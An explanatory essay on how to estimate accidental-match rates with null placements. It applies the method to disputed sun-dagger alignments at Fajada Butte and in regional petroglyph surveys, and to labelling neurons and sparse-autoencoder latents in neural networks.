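# Estimating False-Alarm Rates by Random Placement: From Sun-Dagger Surveys to Neural Network Interpretability

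## Chance matches in rock art and in neural networks

Random placement is a way to estimate how many of the matches in a search are accidents. The searcher creates candidates that can match only by coincidence, counts how often they do, and compares that rate with the results of the real search.

Archaeoastronomers and interpretability researchers both need to estimate how often a match would occur by chance. Archaeoastronomers study how earlier peoples observed the sky, and they look for rock carvings that a beam of sunlight strikes in a way that seems meaningful on a significant date. Interpretability researchers study the inner workings of neural networks, and they look for an internal part that responds to a particular idea, such as the colour blue or the Golden Gate Bridge. In either field, a single match may be an accident, however neat it looks, because the desert holds many carvings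 and shadows and a network holds many internal parts. A match proves little until we know how many places the searcher looked and how often chance would produce one that looks just as good.

### Light on carved rock

A petroglyph is a figure pecked or cut into rock. In the American Southwest, the rock often has a dark natural coating called desert varnish. According to the National Park Service's *What are Petroglyphs*, carvers chipped through the varnish with a stone chisel and a hammerstone to expose the lighter rock underneath. Archaeologists estimate that one monument in the Rio Grande Valley may have over 25,000 images along 17 miles of escarpment. On a hill only about 45 feet high near Tucson, Arizona, an archaeologist counted 146 carved panels in an hour and a half.

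Every ledge and crack above such a panel casts a shadow, and the shadow's edge moves across the rock as the Sun moves. Where two edges converge, the light between them forms a wedge. The Sun's path changes from day to day, so the wedge lands in a slightly different place the next day.

The solar declination describes this yearly drift. It is the Sun's angular distance north or south of the celestial equator, the projection of Earth's equator onto the sky. The *Solar Calculator Glossary* from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, gives its range as −23.44° at the northern winter solstice (around 21 December) to +23.44° at the summer solstice (around 21 June). It is 0° at the equinoxes, around 21 March and 22 September. The Sun passes through every value between the extremes twice a year, so a declination usually corresponds to a pair of dates.

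The drift is fast near the equinoxes and slow near the solstices. The astronomer Bradley Schaefer and James Stamm measured it at a carved spiral near Tucson in *A Case Study of the Picture Rocks Sun Dagger* (2020). The sun's declination changed by 1.6° in the four days after the March equinox, but took 24 days to change by 2.0° before the June solstice. A beam that hits a carving on the solstice will therefore hit nearly the same spot for weeks. According to the National Park Service, light crosses the rings of a small circular carving at Puerco Pueblo, in Arizona's Petrified Forest, for about two weeks around 21 June.

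A sun dagger is a narrow wedge of sunlight that crosses a petroglyph and is claimed to mark a date such as a solstice. The best-known one, on Fajada Butte in Chaco Canyon, New Mexico, became known in 1979. The indicated declination is the Sun's declination when the light meets the carving in the claimed way.

The claim is that someone long ago chose the spot, or shaped the rock above it, so that the light would fall there on that day. Schaefer and Stamm therefore define a false alarm as a pattern of light that really does fall on a carving but that the carver never intended, even though it can look exactly like an intended one.

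The rate of chance matches depends heavily on the match criterion, the rule that decides whether a candidate counts. A strict rule might require a thin wedge of light to touch the exact centre of a spiral on a solstice or an equinox, while a loose one might accept a patch of light of any shape anywhere near the figure. Schaefer and Stamm argue that under a rule that loose, nearly every petroglyph that works as a sun dagger on one date can also work on almost any other.

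### Concepts inside a network

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output through successive layers of arithmetic. A neuron is one unit in a layer. For each input, it takes a numerical value called its activation, or in a language model, one value for each word or piece of a word. The activations of a whole layer form a list of numbers, or vector, which researchers treat as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Training sets the numerical weights that connect the layers, but nobody assigns a meaning to any neuron, so researchers have to investigate what each one does.

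*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the example of a neuron for blue to explain when a researcher may say that a neuron "represents" a concept. The neuron's activation is large wherever the text has the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere. When a researcher raises or lowers the activation, the model's output also shifts towards or away from blue things.

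Testing that last condition takes an experiment, but many searches rely on correlation alone. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) describes a common practical criterion, under which a neuron represents a concept if its activation can classify inputs by that concept. The searcher collects a set of inputs, labels each one for the presence of each concept, scores the similarity between the neuron's activations and each set of labels, and keeps the concept with the highest score. Some concept always scores highest, so every neuron is assigned one unless the searcher also sets a minimum score.

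The choice of score matters as much for neurons as the shape of the light does for rock art. In one simulation by Yan and colleagues, a neuron is active on 5% of inputs and a concept is present in one input in a thousand. The neuron is active on 90% of the inputs that contain the concept. Its accuracy, meaning the share of inputs on which neuron and label agree, is 95.1%, but an equally active neuron with no relation to the concept would score 94.9%. Both neuron and concept are off nearly all the time, so they nearly always agree. Precision, the share of the neuron's active inputs that contain the concept, separates the two cases better, at 1.8% against 0.1%. It also shows that the concept would be a poor label even for the related neuron. A search that required only 90% accuracy would accept practically every unrelated neuron that is active this rarely.

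Single neurons are often hard to label because many respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated. One proposed reason is that networks store concepts as directions in activation space, with many more directions than neurons. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives a toy example in which the vector for a sentence is the sum of the vectors for its concepts. If "dogs" has the vector [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" has the vector [0.6, 1.8], then "dogs jump" has the vector [2.6, 1.5], and both concepts contribute to both numbers.

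A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train to undo such sums. It takes an activation vector h and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ĥ is the rewritten vector and z lists how strongly each dictionary entry contributes. The first term punishes a poor copy. The second punishes the use of many entries at once, and λ sets how heavily. The dictionary may have tens of thousands or even millions of entries, as *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

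Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. Many writers call it a feature, but *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several other uses of that word, including any direction in activation space and a node in a circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) also distinguishes the vehicle of a representation (the internal signal) from its content (what it is about), and "feature" can mean either. "Latent" refers only to the vehicle, whether or not it has any content.

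A person or a language model labels a latent afterwards, by reading the inputs that activate it most strongly and writing down what they seem to share. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) also mentions causal intervention as a way to interpret a latent. In a famous example of intervention, researchers amplified a component labeled "Golden Gate Bridge", and the model's responses kept returning to the bridge.

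To build a probe, a researcher first picks a concept and then trains a simple classifier to predict it from the model's activations. In a linear probe, the classifier is a weighted sum of the activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but Barez and colleagues stress that it does not show that the model uses that information. They also stress that a probe may succeed by relying on something that is only correlated with the concept, as word frequency is with part of speech.

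In a network, a match is accidental if the search would have returned it even with no connection between the unit and the concept.

### Three quantities behind "false-alarm rate"

Writers use "false-alarm rate" for quantities that can differ greatly. Schaefer and Stamm apply it both to a share of carvings (between a fifth and a third) and to a number of light wedges per hillside (one to five), so it helps to give these quantities separate names.

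The chance match rate, p, is the probability that a single candidate (a place on the rock or a unit in the network) meets the match criterion by accident. It depends entirely on how strict the criterion is.

The expected number of chance matches in a search of N candidates is N times p, where p is the probability that a single candidate matches by chance. *Towards Accurate Estimation of the Proportion of True Null Hypotheses* gives a standard example from genetics. Suppose a laboratory compares 10,000 genes between two identical conditions, using a test that each gene has a 5% chance of passing by luck. On average, 500 genes will pass.

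The false share is the fraction of reported matches that are accidental. Readers of a published list of sun daggers or labelled neurons usually want this number most, but they can't calculate it from p or Np alone.

The probability of at least one accident in a search follows from p and N. If the candidates are independent, each escapes an accidental match with probability 1 − p, and all N escape with probability (1 − p)^N. So

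P(at least one accident) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each of 200 candidates has a one in a hundred chance of meeting a criterion by luck, the expected number of accidental matches is 200 × 0.01 = 2. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%, and the chance of three or more is about one in three. A searcher who found one match and reported that the odds against it were a hundred to one would be right about that candidate but would badly understate how likely the search was to produce a match by luck.

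Candidates are seldom independent. One notch in a cliff can throw light on several neighbouring carvings, and the activations of neurons in the same layer are often correlated. Dependence does not change the expected number of chance matches, Np, but it can greatly change the probability of getting at least one. If all 200 candidates are copies of one another, either all of them match or none does, so the probability of any chance match is only 1%. But when they do match, the searcher sees 200 matches and may mistake them for 200 separate pieces of evidence.

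N can also be hard to count. An archaeologist who would have accepted a match at either solstice or at an equinox has tested each carving against three declinations. A researcher who compares 10,000 neurons with 1,000 concepts has made ten million comparisons, even if the paper describes only one. N also includes candidates that the searcher glanced at and dropped, which published accounts rarely list.

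Calculating the false share from p also requires knowing how many genuine matches exist. The invented counts below describe a search of 10,025 latents for one concept, which 25 of them actually track.

| | Meets the criterion | Does not meet it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No connection with the concept | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Really tracks the concept | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| All latents | 120 | 9,905 | 10,025 |

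The chance match rate is 100 in 10,000, or 1%, but the false share of reported matches is 100 in 120, or 83%, because unconnected latents are so common. If 2,500 latents had tracked the concept and the criterion had caught 2,000 of them, the same 100 chance matches would have made up less than 5% of the reported matches.

In practice the searcher sees only the bottom row, because the true status of each candidate is usually unknown, as *A statistical method for the conservative adjustment of false discovery rate (q-value)* notes of its own version of this table. But a searcher with a good estimate of p can estimate the share of reported matches that are accidental by dividing Np by the number of reported matches. Here that gives 100.25/120, or about 84%. The estimate is slightly too high because N includes the few latents that really track the concept and so cannot match by accident.

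The gap between the two rates also appears in real records. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, tabulates a set of American tornado forecasts from 1884. Of the 100 forecasts of a tornado, 72 were wrong. But there were 2,752 occasions without a tornado, and only 2.6% of them had a false forecast. Both figures are correct, so supporters and critics of the forecaster could each cite the one that suited them.

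A searcher might want to control either of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability that a whole search returns at least one accidental match. The false discovery rate is the expected proportion of returned matches that are accidental, with the proportion counted as zero when the search returns nothing.

The Bonferroni correction, the usual way to control the family-wise error rate, divides the tolerated risk by the number of candidates. For a 5% risk over 200 candidates, p must be 0.00025 or lower. The correction works even when the candidates depend on one another, but it rejects many genuine matches. Controlling the false discovery rate, a method that *Gene expression in large pedigrees* traces to the statisticians Benjamini and Hochberg, is more lenient. At a 5% level, it allows chance matches to make up, on average, at most 5% of the reported matches.

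Yan and colleagues apply the Bonferroni idea to finding the concept a neuron detects. With 10,000 independently drawn inputs, their formula puts the measured accuracy for one pre-chosen concept within 1.4 percentage points of its true value, with 95% confidence. For 1,000 concepts at once, the margin widens to 2.3 points at the same confidence. This margin accounts only for random variation in which inputs are drawn. They also imagine a chest X-ray model with a neuron that supposedly detects lung opacity but actually responds to a hospital's markings on the film. If the markings and the opacity occur together in the data, a larger sample of the same data will not expose the mistake.

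### Measuring p with null placements

Researchers can calculate p for dice or cards, but no formula gives the probability that a wedge of light will cross a spiral on a given hillside at the solstice, or that a latent with no connection to bridges will score well on pictures of bridges. They have to measure these probabilities using null placements. A null placement is a candidate position, direction, network or set of labels that the researcher has arranged so that any match is accidental.

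In a well-known 2009 neuroscience study, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. Because the fish was dead, every such spot was a chance match. The analysis did not correct for the number of spots tested.

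*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for the same kind of check on neural networks and lists several ways to do it with little computation. A researcher can replace a network's trained weights with random ones, randomly rotate its activation space, or shuffle the labels so they no longer match their inputs. Several of these require at most one run of the network. The equivalent check on a hillside is slower because someone has to pick spots without carvings and watch how the light falls on them.

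If k out of B null placements meet the criterion, the estimate of p is k/B. The same criterion must apply to the null placements and the real candidates, including any leniency that crept in during the real search.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says that B, the number of null draws, need not be large, since a test with 20 draws can yield a p-value of 1/21, just under the customary 5%. Twenty draws are enough to test one finding stated in advance, but far too few to estimate p for a long search. If none of 20 independent null placements match, the true p could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence), which would mean about 28 chance matches in a search of 200 candidates. Lowering that upper limit to about one chance match would take some 600 null placements without a match.

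A shortcut for networks is to repeat the entire search on each null network and record the best score, instead of testing null candidates one at a time. Twenty repetitions are enough to test, at the 5% level, whether the best real match beats what a search of that size finds by chance. Repeating the whole search automatically accounts for the number of candidates, and for the dependence between them to the extent that the null networks preserve it.

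It is harder to ensure that the null placements resemble the real candidates in everything except the property being tested. Points scattered at random over a hillside will include faces that stay in shade all day, where no carver would have tried to make a sun dagger and no wedge can appear. Including these points makes the estimate of p too small. Null networks raise a similar difficulty because each kind removes something different. Shuffling the labels removes any link between the input and the concept. Randomising the weights removes what the network learned, but its activations still depend on the input words, which may reveal the concept. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore treats cases as harder when an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a randomised network.

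## Fajada Butte: many claimed alignments on a few carvings

Fajada Butte rises 135 metres at the south entrance of Chaco Canyon. From about AD 900 to 1150 the canyon was the centre of a Pueblo society that built multistorey houses and an extensive road system. In June 1977 the artist Anna Sofaer, while helping to survey the butte's petroglyphs, noticed sunlight falling on a carved spiral near the summit. Over the next few years she and her colleagues reported matches for more and more dates, carvings and kinds of shadow. They took the growing list as evidence of design, but considering more possibilities also made chance matches more likely.

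### Three slabs and two spirals

In *A Unique Solar Marking Construct*, Sofaer, Zinser and Sinclair (1979) describe three sandstone slabs that lean against a cliff. Each slab is 2 to 3 metres tall and weighs about two tonnes, and the gaps between them are 10 cm wide. The cliff behind the slabs has two carved spirals, a large one of 34 by 41 cm with nine and a half turns and a small one of 9 by 13 cm with two and a half. The slabs shade both spirals until late morning, when sunlight begins to pass through the gaps. The team photographed the light every 30 seconds on days about a month apart, from June to December 1978.

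At the summer solstice, a spot of light appears on the top turn of the large spiral at 11:05 sundial time, where noon is when the Sun is due south. The spot stretches into a thin wedge, passes through the centre of the spiral at about 11:13, and vanishes near the bottom 18 minutes after it appeared. By comparing photographs, the team detected that the wedge had moved 2 mm to the right by 25 June. After a month it passes 3.2 cm from the centre.

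That match involves one date, one carving, one shape of light and one point on the carving. The same article adds several more matches. At the equinoxes a second wedge, from the other gap, passes through the centre of the small spiral, while a band of light crosses the large spiral about 7 cm right of centre, between the fourth and fifth turns, which the team describe as the middle of its nine turns. At the winter solstice two bands lie in the outermost grooves of the large spiral and frame it. Earlier that day a wedge passes through the bottom of a loop attached to the small spiral. The team also count a near-absence of light as a match. At the summer solstice the left gap admits the Sun for only two minutes, and they estimate that it may have admitted none a thousand years ago.

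So a match could occur at three declinations and on either spiral. It could fall at a spiral's centre, at its outer edge, between the two or on a loop, and it could consist of a wedge, a band, a pair of bands or an absence of light. Sunlight reaches the spirals for 18 minutes around midday at the summer solstice but for three hours or more at the winter solstice, so the winter bands have far longer to drift through a position that looks symmetrical.

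### Adding the Moon

The Moon's declination swings north and south every month, and the size of the swing varies over an 18.6-year cycle. The Moon reaches about 28.5° north and south at a major standstill, well beyond the Sun's limits, but only about 18° at a minor standstill about nine years later.

The 1979 article speculated that moonlight on the large spiral would dwindle to nothing at the major standstill. It also matched the spiral's ten turns on the left and nine on the right to the 9 or 10 years between standstills, and to an eclipse cycle of the same length. It matched the total of nineteen to the 19 years after which a full moon returns to the same date. A count that can stand for several cycles is weak evidence for any one of them. Other counts could also have matched a cycle, as twelve or thirteen turns could have stood for the months of the year.

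In 1982 Sofaer, Rolf Sinclair and LeRoy Doggett added two moonrise shadows to the claimed alignments. At the minor standstill a shadow edge crosses the centre of the large spiral, and at the major standstill it touches the outer edge. Sofaer and Sinclair (1983), in *Astronomical Markings at Three Sites on Fajada Butte*, concede that the rising Sun can also cast the minor-standstill shadow, on dates away from the solstices and equinoxes. They call it lunar because it pairs with the major-standstill shadow, which the Sun can never cast. Adding lunar standstills to a list of solstices and equinoxes therefore turns this shadow from a miss into a match.

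They also corrected the earlier lunar claims. New measurements ruled out the speculation about vanishing moonlight, because a cliff edge 10 metres above the slabs blocks the Moon when it is that high. The astronomer Michael Zeilik, a critic of the site's interpretation, had told them that as many as 13 moonrises in a standstill year could meet their criterion, not the four they had reported. Sofaer and Sinclair thought the larger number made the marking easier to conceive and achieve. It also makes an accidental match easier, because a criterion that 13 moonrises can meet allows a wider range of declinations than one that only four can.

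Their better lunar evidence is a pair of grooves that someone pecked into the rock, each aligned with one of the moonrise shadows. But the groove for the major standstill was found in a later examination, after the team had proposed the shadow it matches.

### Adding noon

Sofaer and Sinclair then added two sites lower on the butte. The east site has a rattlesnake, a rectangular figure and a spiral, and the west site has a double spiral and another rectangular figure. Shadows cross all five carvings near solar noon, and noon became a separate target.

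The total reached 13 markings, six at the slabs and seven at the two new sites. By the authors' count, these indicate at least 17 "key points", meaning extremes or midpoints of a solar or lunar cycle, including the Sun's noon passage. A single shadow can therefore count twice, once for noon and once for a solstice or equinox.

The east spiral shows why the alignments are hard to count. A shadow edge crosses it within ten minutes of noon throughout the year. The shadow forms a wedge at the summer solstice, marks off a quarter of the spiral at the equinox and cuts it in half at the winter solstice. Each season's pattern was reported as a marking. The changing shapes are separate observations, but their closeness to noon is largely one fact about the rock, observed three times. A moment of symmetry is also unsurprising in itself, because a shadow edge that sweeps across a round figure will usually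 pass through the middle at some point.

A rough model shows how much a longer list of targets can matter. Suppose that on each target date an edge of light falls at random within a strip 36 cm wide, centred on the large spiral, and that a miss of up to 1 cm still counts. The chance of hitting the centre on one date named in advance is 2/36, or about 6%. If the left and right edges and the points halfway to them also count, the chance becomes 10/36, or 28%. With five independent target dates, the chance of at least one match is

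1 − (26/36)⁵ ≈ 80%.

The expected number of accidental matches is 1.4, 25 times the figure for one point on one date. It is even higher if a searcher adds the dates and points after seeing where the light falls, because the searcher will favour places that are already lit.

### A natural rockfall

Sofaer and her colleagues argued in 1979 that people had set the slabs in place. The slabs had once formed a single block on the cliff to the left, and had since moved at least 2 metres sideways while their common centre of gravity fell only about 80 cm. The team found no impact marks, little rubble, and smaller stones that seemed to prop the slabs up. They also quoted the archaeologist R. G. Vivian, who thought two top edges might show signs of pecking and grinding.

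Vivian later co-authored the main objection, *Anasazi solar marker* (Newman, Mark and Vivian, 1982), which concluded that the slabs appear to be a natural rockfall and were not built by the Anasazi, an older name for the Ancestral Pueblo people. *The 3-Slab Slit*, from the High Altitude Observatory, a solar research institute in Colorado, gives a similar account, in which the block toppled from the cliff and split along two weak layers when it landed.

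The alignments could be deliberate even if the slabs fell naturally. Newman and colleagues thought people probably carved the spirals after the rockfall, having watched the light through several yearly cycles. But a natural rockfall limits what the carvers could have designed. They could choose the large spiral's centre and width, which is enough to place the summer wedge on the centre and the winter bands at the edges. They could place the small spiral for the equinox. They could not also adjust the moonrise shadows unless they moved or reshaped a slab.

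Sofaer and Sinclair replied that the rocks could have fallen close to their present positions and that people could then have shifted them in small steps. They inferred these adjustments mainly from the number and precision of the matches. That inference depends on the matches being unlikely to arise by chance, so it cannot be independent evidence against chance. Tool marks on the slabs could provide independent evidence if specialists agreed on them.

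### What the sceptics accept

According to Schaefer and Stamm, Zeilik and the archaeoastronomer John Carlson suggested early on that the summer wedge itself might be a coincidence, which was a reasonable view at the time. Zeilik also objected that the site could not predict the solstice to the day. The wedge touches the centre of the spiral for about four minutes a day over roughly two weeks, so it is a poor calendar, though it could still have been a deliberate commemoration of the season.

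The objection to the lunar markings is stronger. Sofaer and Sinclair acknowledge that no ethnographic report describes knowledge of the 18.6-year cycle among the historical Pueblos, although they see a possible hint of it in one pueblo's creation story. They add that fewer than 20 of the 80 or more pueblos that existed when the Spanish arrived survived long enough for ethnographers to study them, so the lack of reports is not conclusive. High Altitude Observatory's *Lunar Astronomy* treats the lunar readings as only plausible conjectures.

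Schaefer and Stamm report a strong consensus that at most two of the sun daggers at the slabs are intentional. The best candidates are the summer wedge on the large spiral and the equinox wedge on the small one. Schaefer and Stamm see nothing in the winter bands that distinguishes the solstice from other dates, since light moves back and forth across the spiral all year. Sofaer's team, however, saw the bands frame the spiral only within a week of the solstice. Regional surveys have since strengthened the case that people made some sun daggers deliberately, but they cannot support every date claimed for this site.

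### Does redundancy count as evidence?

Sofaer and Sinclair anticipated the objection that the alignments could be due to chance. They granted that shadows might cross some randomly placed carvings at significant times, but thought chance could not easily explain the pairings of markings, the repeated use of the same carvings, the repeated fit between simple shadows and the geometry of the figures, or the consistent use of spirals.

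The repeated use of the large spiral is some evidence against chance. In the rough model above, matches on all five dates would occur by chance only about once in 600 trials. But this figure assumes that the spiral was placed at random. If the carver fitted it to the summer and winter patterns, only the other three matches could be due to chance, and their probability is (10/36)³, or about 2%. If two edges of light cross the spiral on each date instead of one, the probability rises to 11%. Two is a modest allowance, because nine separate surfaces of the slabs cast the shadows and some of the patterns move for hours.

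Those calculations also multiply probabilities as if each match were independent, which is doubtful. Sofaer and Sinclair note that each slab helps to form up to five markings, so a shift of 2 or 3 cm would probably destroy more than one. They interpret this sensitivity as a sign of careful placement, but any pile of rocks has it, because moving one rock moves every shadow it casts. Several matches may therefore result from how one slab happened to come to rest, though not necessarily all of them, since different parts of a slab cast different shadows. The matches should count as more than one piece of evidence, but fewer than the number listed.

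The pairings are weaker evidence. At the equinox, a shadow touches the rattlesnake's head, body and rattles at the same time as another quarters the nearby spiral. Sofaer and Sinclair say that unrelated edges cast the two shadows, but shadows will often cross neighbouring figures at similar times because the whole group of carvings passes from sun to shade around midday. The alignment along the snake's body is a more specific match, because it is visibly off two weeks before or after the equinox, when the Sun's declination differs by more than 5° from its equinox value.

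Four of the seven listed carvings are spirals, and the other three are a snake and two rectangular figures. Whether four is enough to suggest a consistent use of spirals depends on how common spirals are among the carvings that nobody matched to anything. Spirals can be very common. Schaefer and Stamm mention 37 on one hilltop near Tucson, in an area of 14 by 8 metres.

Sofaer and Sinclair's team also surveyed all the prominent landforms in the Chaco region and found no other astronomical marking sites. If accidental matches were as easy to find as the sceptics supposed, the survey should have found some. Calculating a chance match rate from this result would require knowing how many carvings the surveyors watched, on how many days, and whether they accepted noon crossings, framing bands and moonrise shadows as readily as they did on Fajada Butte.

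### Five of twenty at noon

The noon claim is easier to test because it includes the total number of petroglyphs as well as the number that fit. According to Schaefer and Stamm's summary, light interacts with five of twenty petroglyphs on the butte within twenty minutes of solar noon, and Sofaer and Sinclair thought this was too many to be chance. In 1988 the historian of astronomy Stephen McCluskey calculated that chance would produce noon interactions at the same rate.

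The famous summer wedge crosses the spiral's centre about 47 minutes too early to count as a noon match. Popular accounts such as the Christian Science Monitor's *Ancient Indian 'sun dagger' tracked the seasons* put the wedge "at noon", and Zeilik complained that the media had changed the phrase "at midday" in one of the team's diagrams to "noon".

Sofaer and Sinclair cite an account of a winter solstice ceremony at Isleta pueblo in which the noon Sun shines through a hole in the roof onto a spot on the floor. Schaefer and Stamm therefore go too far when they also object that no ethnography supports an interest in noon. The account makes noon a more plausible target, but it does not affect how often shadows would cross carvings at noon by accident.

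A binomial calculation shows how much depends on that rate. Suppose that a shadow edge is equally likely to cross a carving at any time in a 12-hour day. The window around noon lasts 40 minutes, so the chance match rate for one crossing is p = 40/720, or about 5.6%. If m independent crossings could each have counted, then p = 1 − (17/18)ᵐ. The probability of at least five matches among twenty independent carvings is

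P(X ≥ 5) = 1 − Σ C(20, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 4.

| Crossings that could count, per carving | Chance match rate p | Expected matches among 20 | Probability of five or more |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5.6% | 1.1 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 10.8% | 2.2 | 6% |
| 3 | 15.8% | 3.2 | 20% |
| 5 | 24.9% | 5.0 | 58% |

Five matches would be strong evidence against chance if each carving had only one crossing, but chance alone should produce five if each had five. McCluskey's verdict implies a rate of about five crossings per carving, which is not hard to reach. A carving often has at least two crossings a day, one as it comes into the sun and one as it goes out. Counting the summer solstice, the equinoxes and the winter solstice separately gives up to six opportunities, though they are not fully independent because the same rock may cast the shadow in more than one season.

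The carvings are not independent either, since the five matches come from only two sites. Suppose, for illustration, that the twenty carvings occupy eight rock faces, and that all the carvings on a face match or fail together. Even at the lowest rate in the table, the chance that two or more faces match is about 7%, compared with a 0.4% chance that five or more carvings match if they are independent.

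The direction the rock faces may matter more than any of this. A vertical wall that faces due east falls into shadow at noon every day of the year, because the Sun then crosses from the eastern half of the sky to the western half. A wall that faces due west comes into sunlight at the same moment. Sofaer and Sinclair describe this pattern on the butte, where the carvings at the east site go from full sun in the morning to full shadow in the afternoon, and those at the west site do the reverse. The surface is irregular, and some of the shadow-casting edges are 30 metres away, so the change need not come exactly at noon. But if the carved faces point nearly east and west, a shadow will cross almost any spot on them close to noon. Bare patches on those faces would therefore make better null placements than random times of day, and they could match as often as the carvings do.

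## The Preston and Fountain surveys: reading chance matches off a histogram

Twenty carvings on one butte are too few to show how often light meets a carving by accident. With many carvings at many sites, a searcher can compare the dates of the matches. Accidental matches should occur across the whole range of the Sun's declination. If carvers placed some figures deliberately, matches should cluster at the declinations they cared about, and matches at other declinations give a rough estimate of how common accidents are.

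### From one spiral to forty-six sites

Robert Preston was an astronomer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and Ann Preston was a sculptor and painter. According to Montgomery, in *Puerco Pueblo Solstice Marker*, they had already read about the Fajada Butte spiral when they stopped at Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona on a drive to Albuquerque. Ann wondered whether a spiral there might do something similar. In Albuquerque they bought a compass and a clinometer, which measures angles of elevation, and went back to the park. The park later gave them a house for three or four years.

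In January 1983 they presented their first results to the American Astronomical Society. The Christian Science Monitor reported that they had identified 56 markers at 19 Arizona sites, which could track the Sun in 89 ways. Kenneth Brecher, a specialist at Boston University, was impressed but wanted to see how the light fell at other times of year, especially on the days just before and after each solstice and equinox. Without such records, a critic could still dismiss the patterns as accidents.

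By 1996 the Prestons had studied 46 sites in Arizona, New Mexico and Utah and documented 109 interactions between light and carvings. John Fountain had meanwhile compiled a database of 219 observations from 45 sites. Both surveys were conference presentations in 1996 and appeared in the same volume in 2005.

The two surveys selected carvings differently, which affects any calculation made from them. The Prestons set out to find every spiral and circle in and around the park. For their histogram of indicated declinations, they exhaustively examined 60 spirals and 46 circles at 14 sites, so their sample includes carvings where nothing notable happens on a solstice. Fountain's database lists reported solar markers, so it includes only carvings where someone noticed a possible solar effect.

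The Prestons used a loose criterion for a match, counting several kinds of interaction. According to ScienceViews' *Solar Calendars*, which draws on a National Park Service fact sheet, a point of light or shadow could pierce the centre of a figure or trace its edge. A shadow line could also suddenly appear or vanish at the centre or edge, or move up to either one and retreat. Five carvings at one site produced a total of 15 solstice interactions. A criterion this loose will make accidental matches common. But it raises their number on every date, so it cannot by itself create a peak at the solstices.

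### Turning a sightline into a declination

A surveyor does not have to wait a year to learn when light will reach a carving. From the centre of the carving, the surveyor measures the direction of the rock edge that casts the shadow. If the edge lies at altitude a above the horizontal and at azimuth A, counted clockwise from north, then the Sun will stand behind it when its declination δ satisfies

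sin δ = sin φ sin a + cos φ cos a cos A,

where φ is the latitude. Take a carving at latitude 35°, roughly that of Petrified Forest, with an edge 40° up in the south-east, at azimuth 126°. The formula gives a declination of almost exactly 0°, so the shadow of that edge crosses the centre of the carving at the equinoxes. An error of one degree in either angle changes the answer by less than a degree. United Press International's *Indian Rock 'Calendars'* (1983) reports that the Prestons took compass measurements at all 19 of their early sites over 18 months.

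This method gives each interaction a number, whether or not the interaction falls on an interesting date. The searcher can then sort the numbers into bins and count how many fall in each.

### Subtracting the background

The Prestons' histogram has three peaks, within 2° of the solstice and equinox declinations of −23.4°, 0° and +23.4°. Between the peaks it is roughly flat, with about 6.6 entries per bin. Schaefer and Stamm take those entries to be accidental and assume that accidental entries are equally common within the peaks, where they can't be told apart from deliberate markers. The excess above that level estimates the number of deliberate markers.

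They put the false share in the equinox bin at 33%. Since that share is 6.6 entries, the bin must hold about 20, of which about 13 are deliberate. Nobody can tell which ones are deliberate, because the subtraction estimates only how many there are.

Schaefer and Stamm give a false share of 18% for the solstices and equinoxes together. The expected number of accidents in these three bins is 3 × 6.6, or about 20, so the bins must hold about 110 entries. The equinox bin has 20 entries, which leaves about 90 for the two solstices. The expected number of accidents among those 90 is 13.2, a false share of only 15%.

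Their other figure, 33%, is the false share among all indicated declinations, including the entries between the peaks, all of which this method counts as accidents. If the peaks contain about 90 deliberate markers, a false share of a third implies about 45 accidents, 20 under the peaks and 25 outside them. A background level estimated from about 25 entries has a random error of about a fifth, which alone would allow the 18% to be anything from 14% to 22%.

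The entries in the histogram are not independent, because one edge of rock can produce several interactions. The Prestons found 13 in a single rock shelter. If the entries were independent and the true average were 6.6 per bin, a bin would reach 20 or more by chance about once in 50,000 trials. If they instead come in clusters of three, the equinox bin contains about seven separate events where chance would produce 2.2, and the probability rises to nearly 1%. That is still fairly good evidence for deliberate equinox markers, though much weaker than it would be if the entries were independent. No plausible amount of clustering would explain the solstice bins, which average about 45 entries each.

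### One chance match rate, several false shares

None of these percentages is a chance match rate. We can't conclude from them that a carver who pecks a spiral on a random rock face has an 18% or a 33% chance of making an accidental sun dagger.

The background allows a rough estimate of p. With 6.6 accidental matches per bin among 106 carvings, the average carving has about a 6% chance of matching any one date named in advance. Strictly, this is an average number of matches per carving, because one carving can match more than once. The estimate assumes the same rate in every bin, but accidental matches make up 33% of all matches at the equinoxes and 15% at the solstices, because genuine solstice markers are much more common than genuine equinox markers.

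The difference matters to anyone applying the results elsewhere. If a hillside had 50 spirals whose carvers had no interest in the Sun, the spirals should still produce about nine matches on the three dates, given the Prestons' background rate and the same generous criterion. An archaeologist who assumed that only 18% of such matches are false would conclude that seven of the nine were deliberate, when none were. The 18% comes from a region and a sample in which deliberate markers were plentiful.

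### Is the background flat?

As the Sun's declination changes, a shadow's track across the rock shifts roughly in proportion. If the carvings lie at random relative to those tracks, equal ranges of declination should produce about equal numbers of matches, giving the histogram a flat background.

This works for a surveyor who measures every sightline, but it works badly for people who find matches by watching, because the Sun's declination changes slowly near the solstices. It is within 2° of the summer solstice value for about 49 days a year and within 2° of the winter value for another 49, but within 2° of zero for only about 20 days, counting both equinoxes. Someone who visited carvings on random days would find more than twice as many accidental matches at each solstice as at both equinoxes combined. Observers who deliberately visit on the solstice would make the imbalance worse. Exhaustive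 measurement should remove most of this bias, provided the surveyors search for matches on other dates as patiently as they do for solstice ones.

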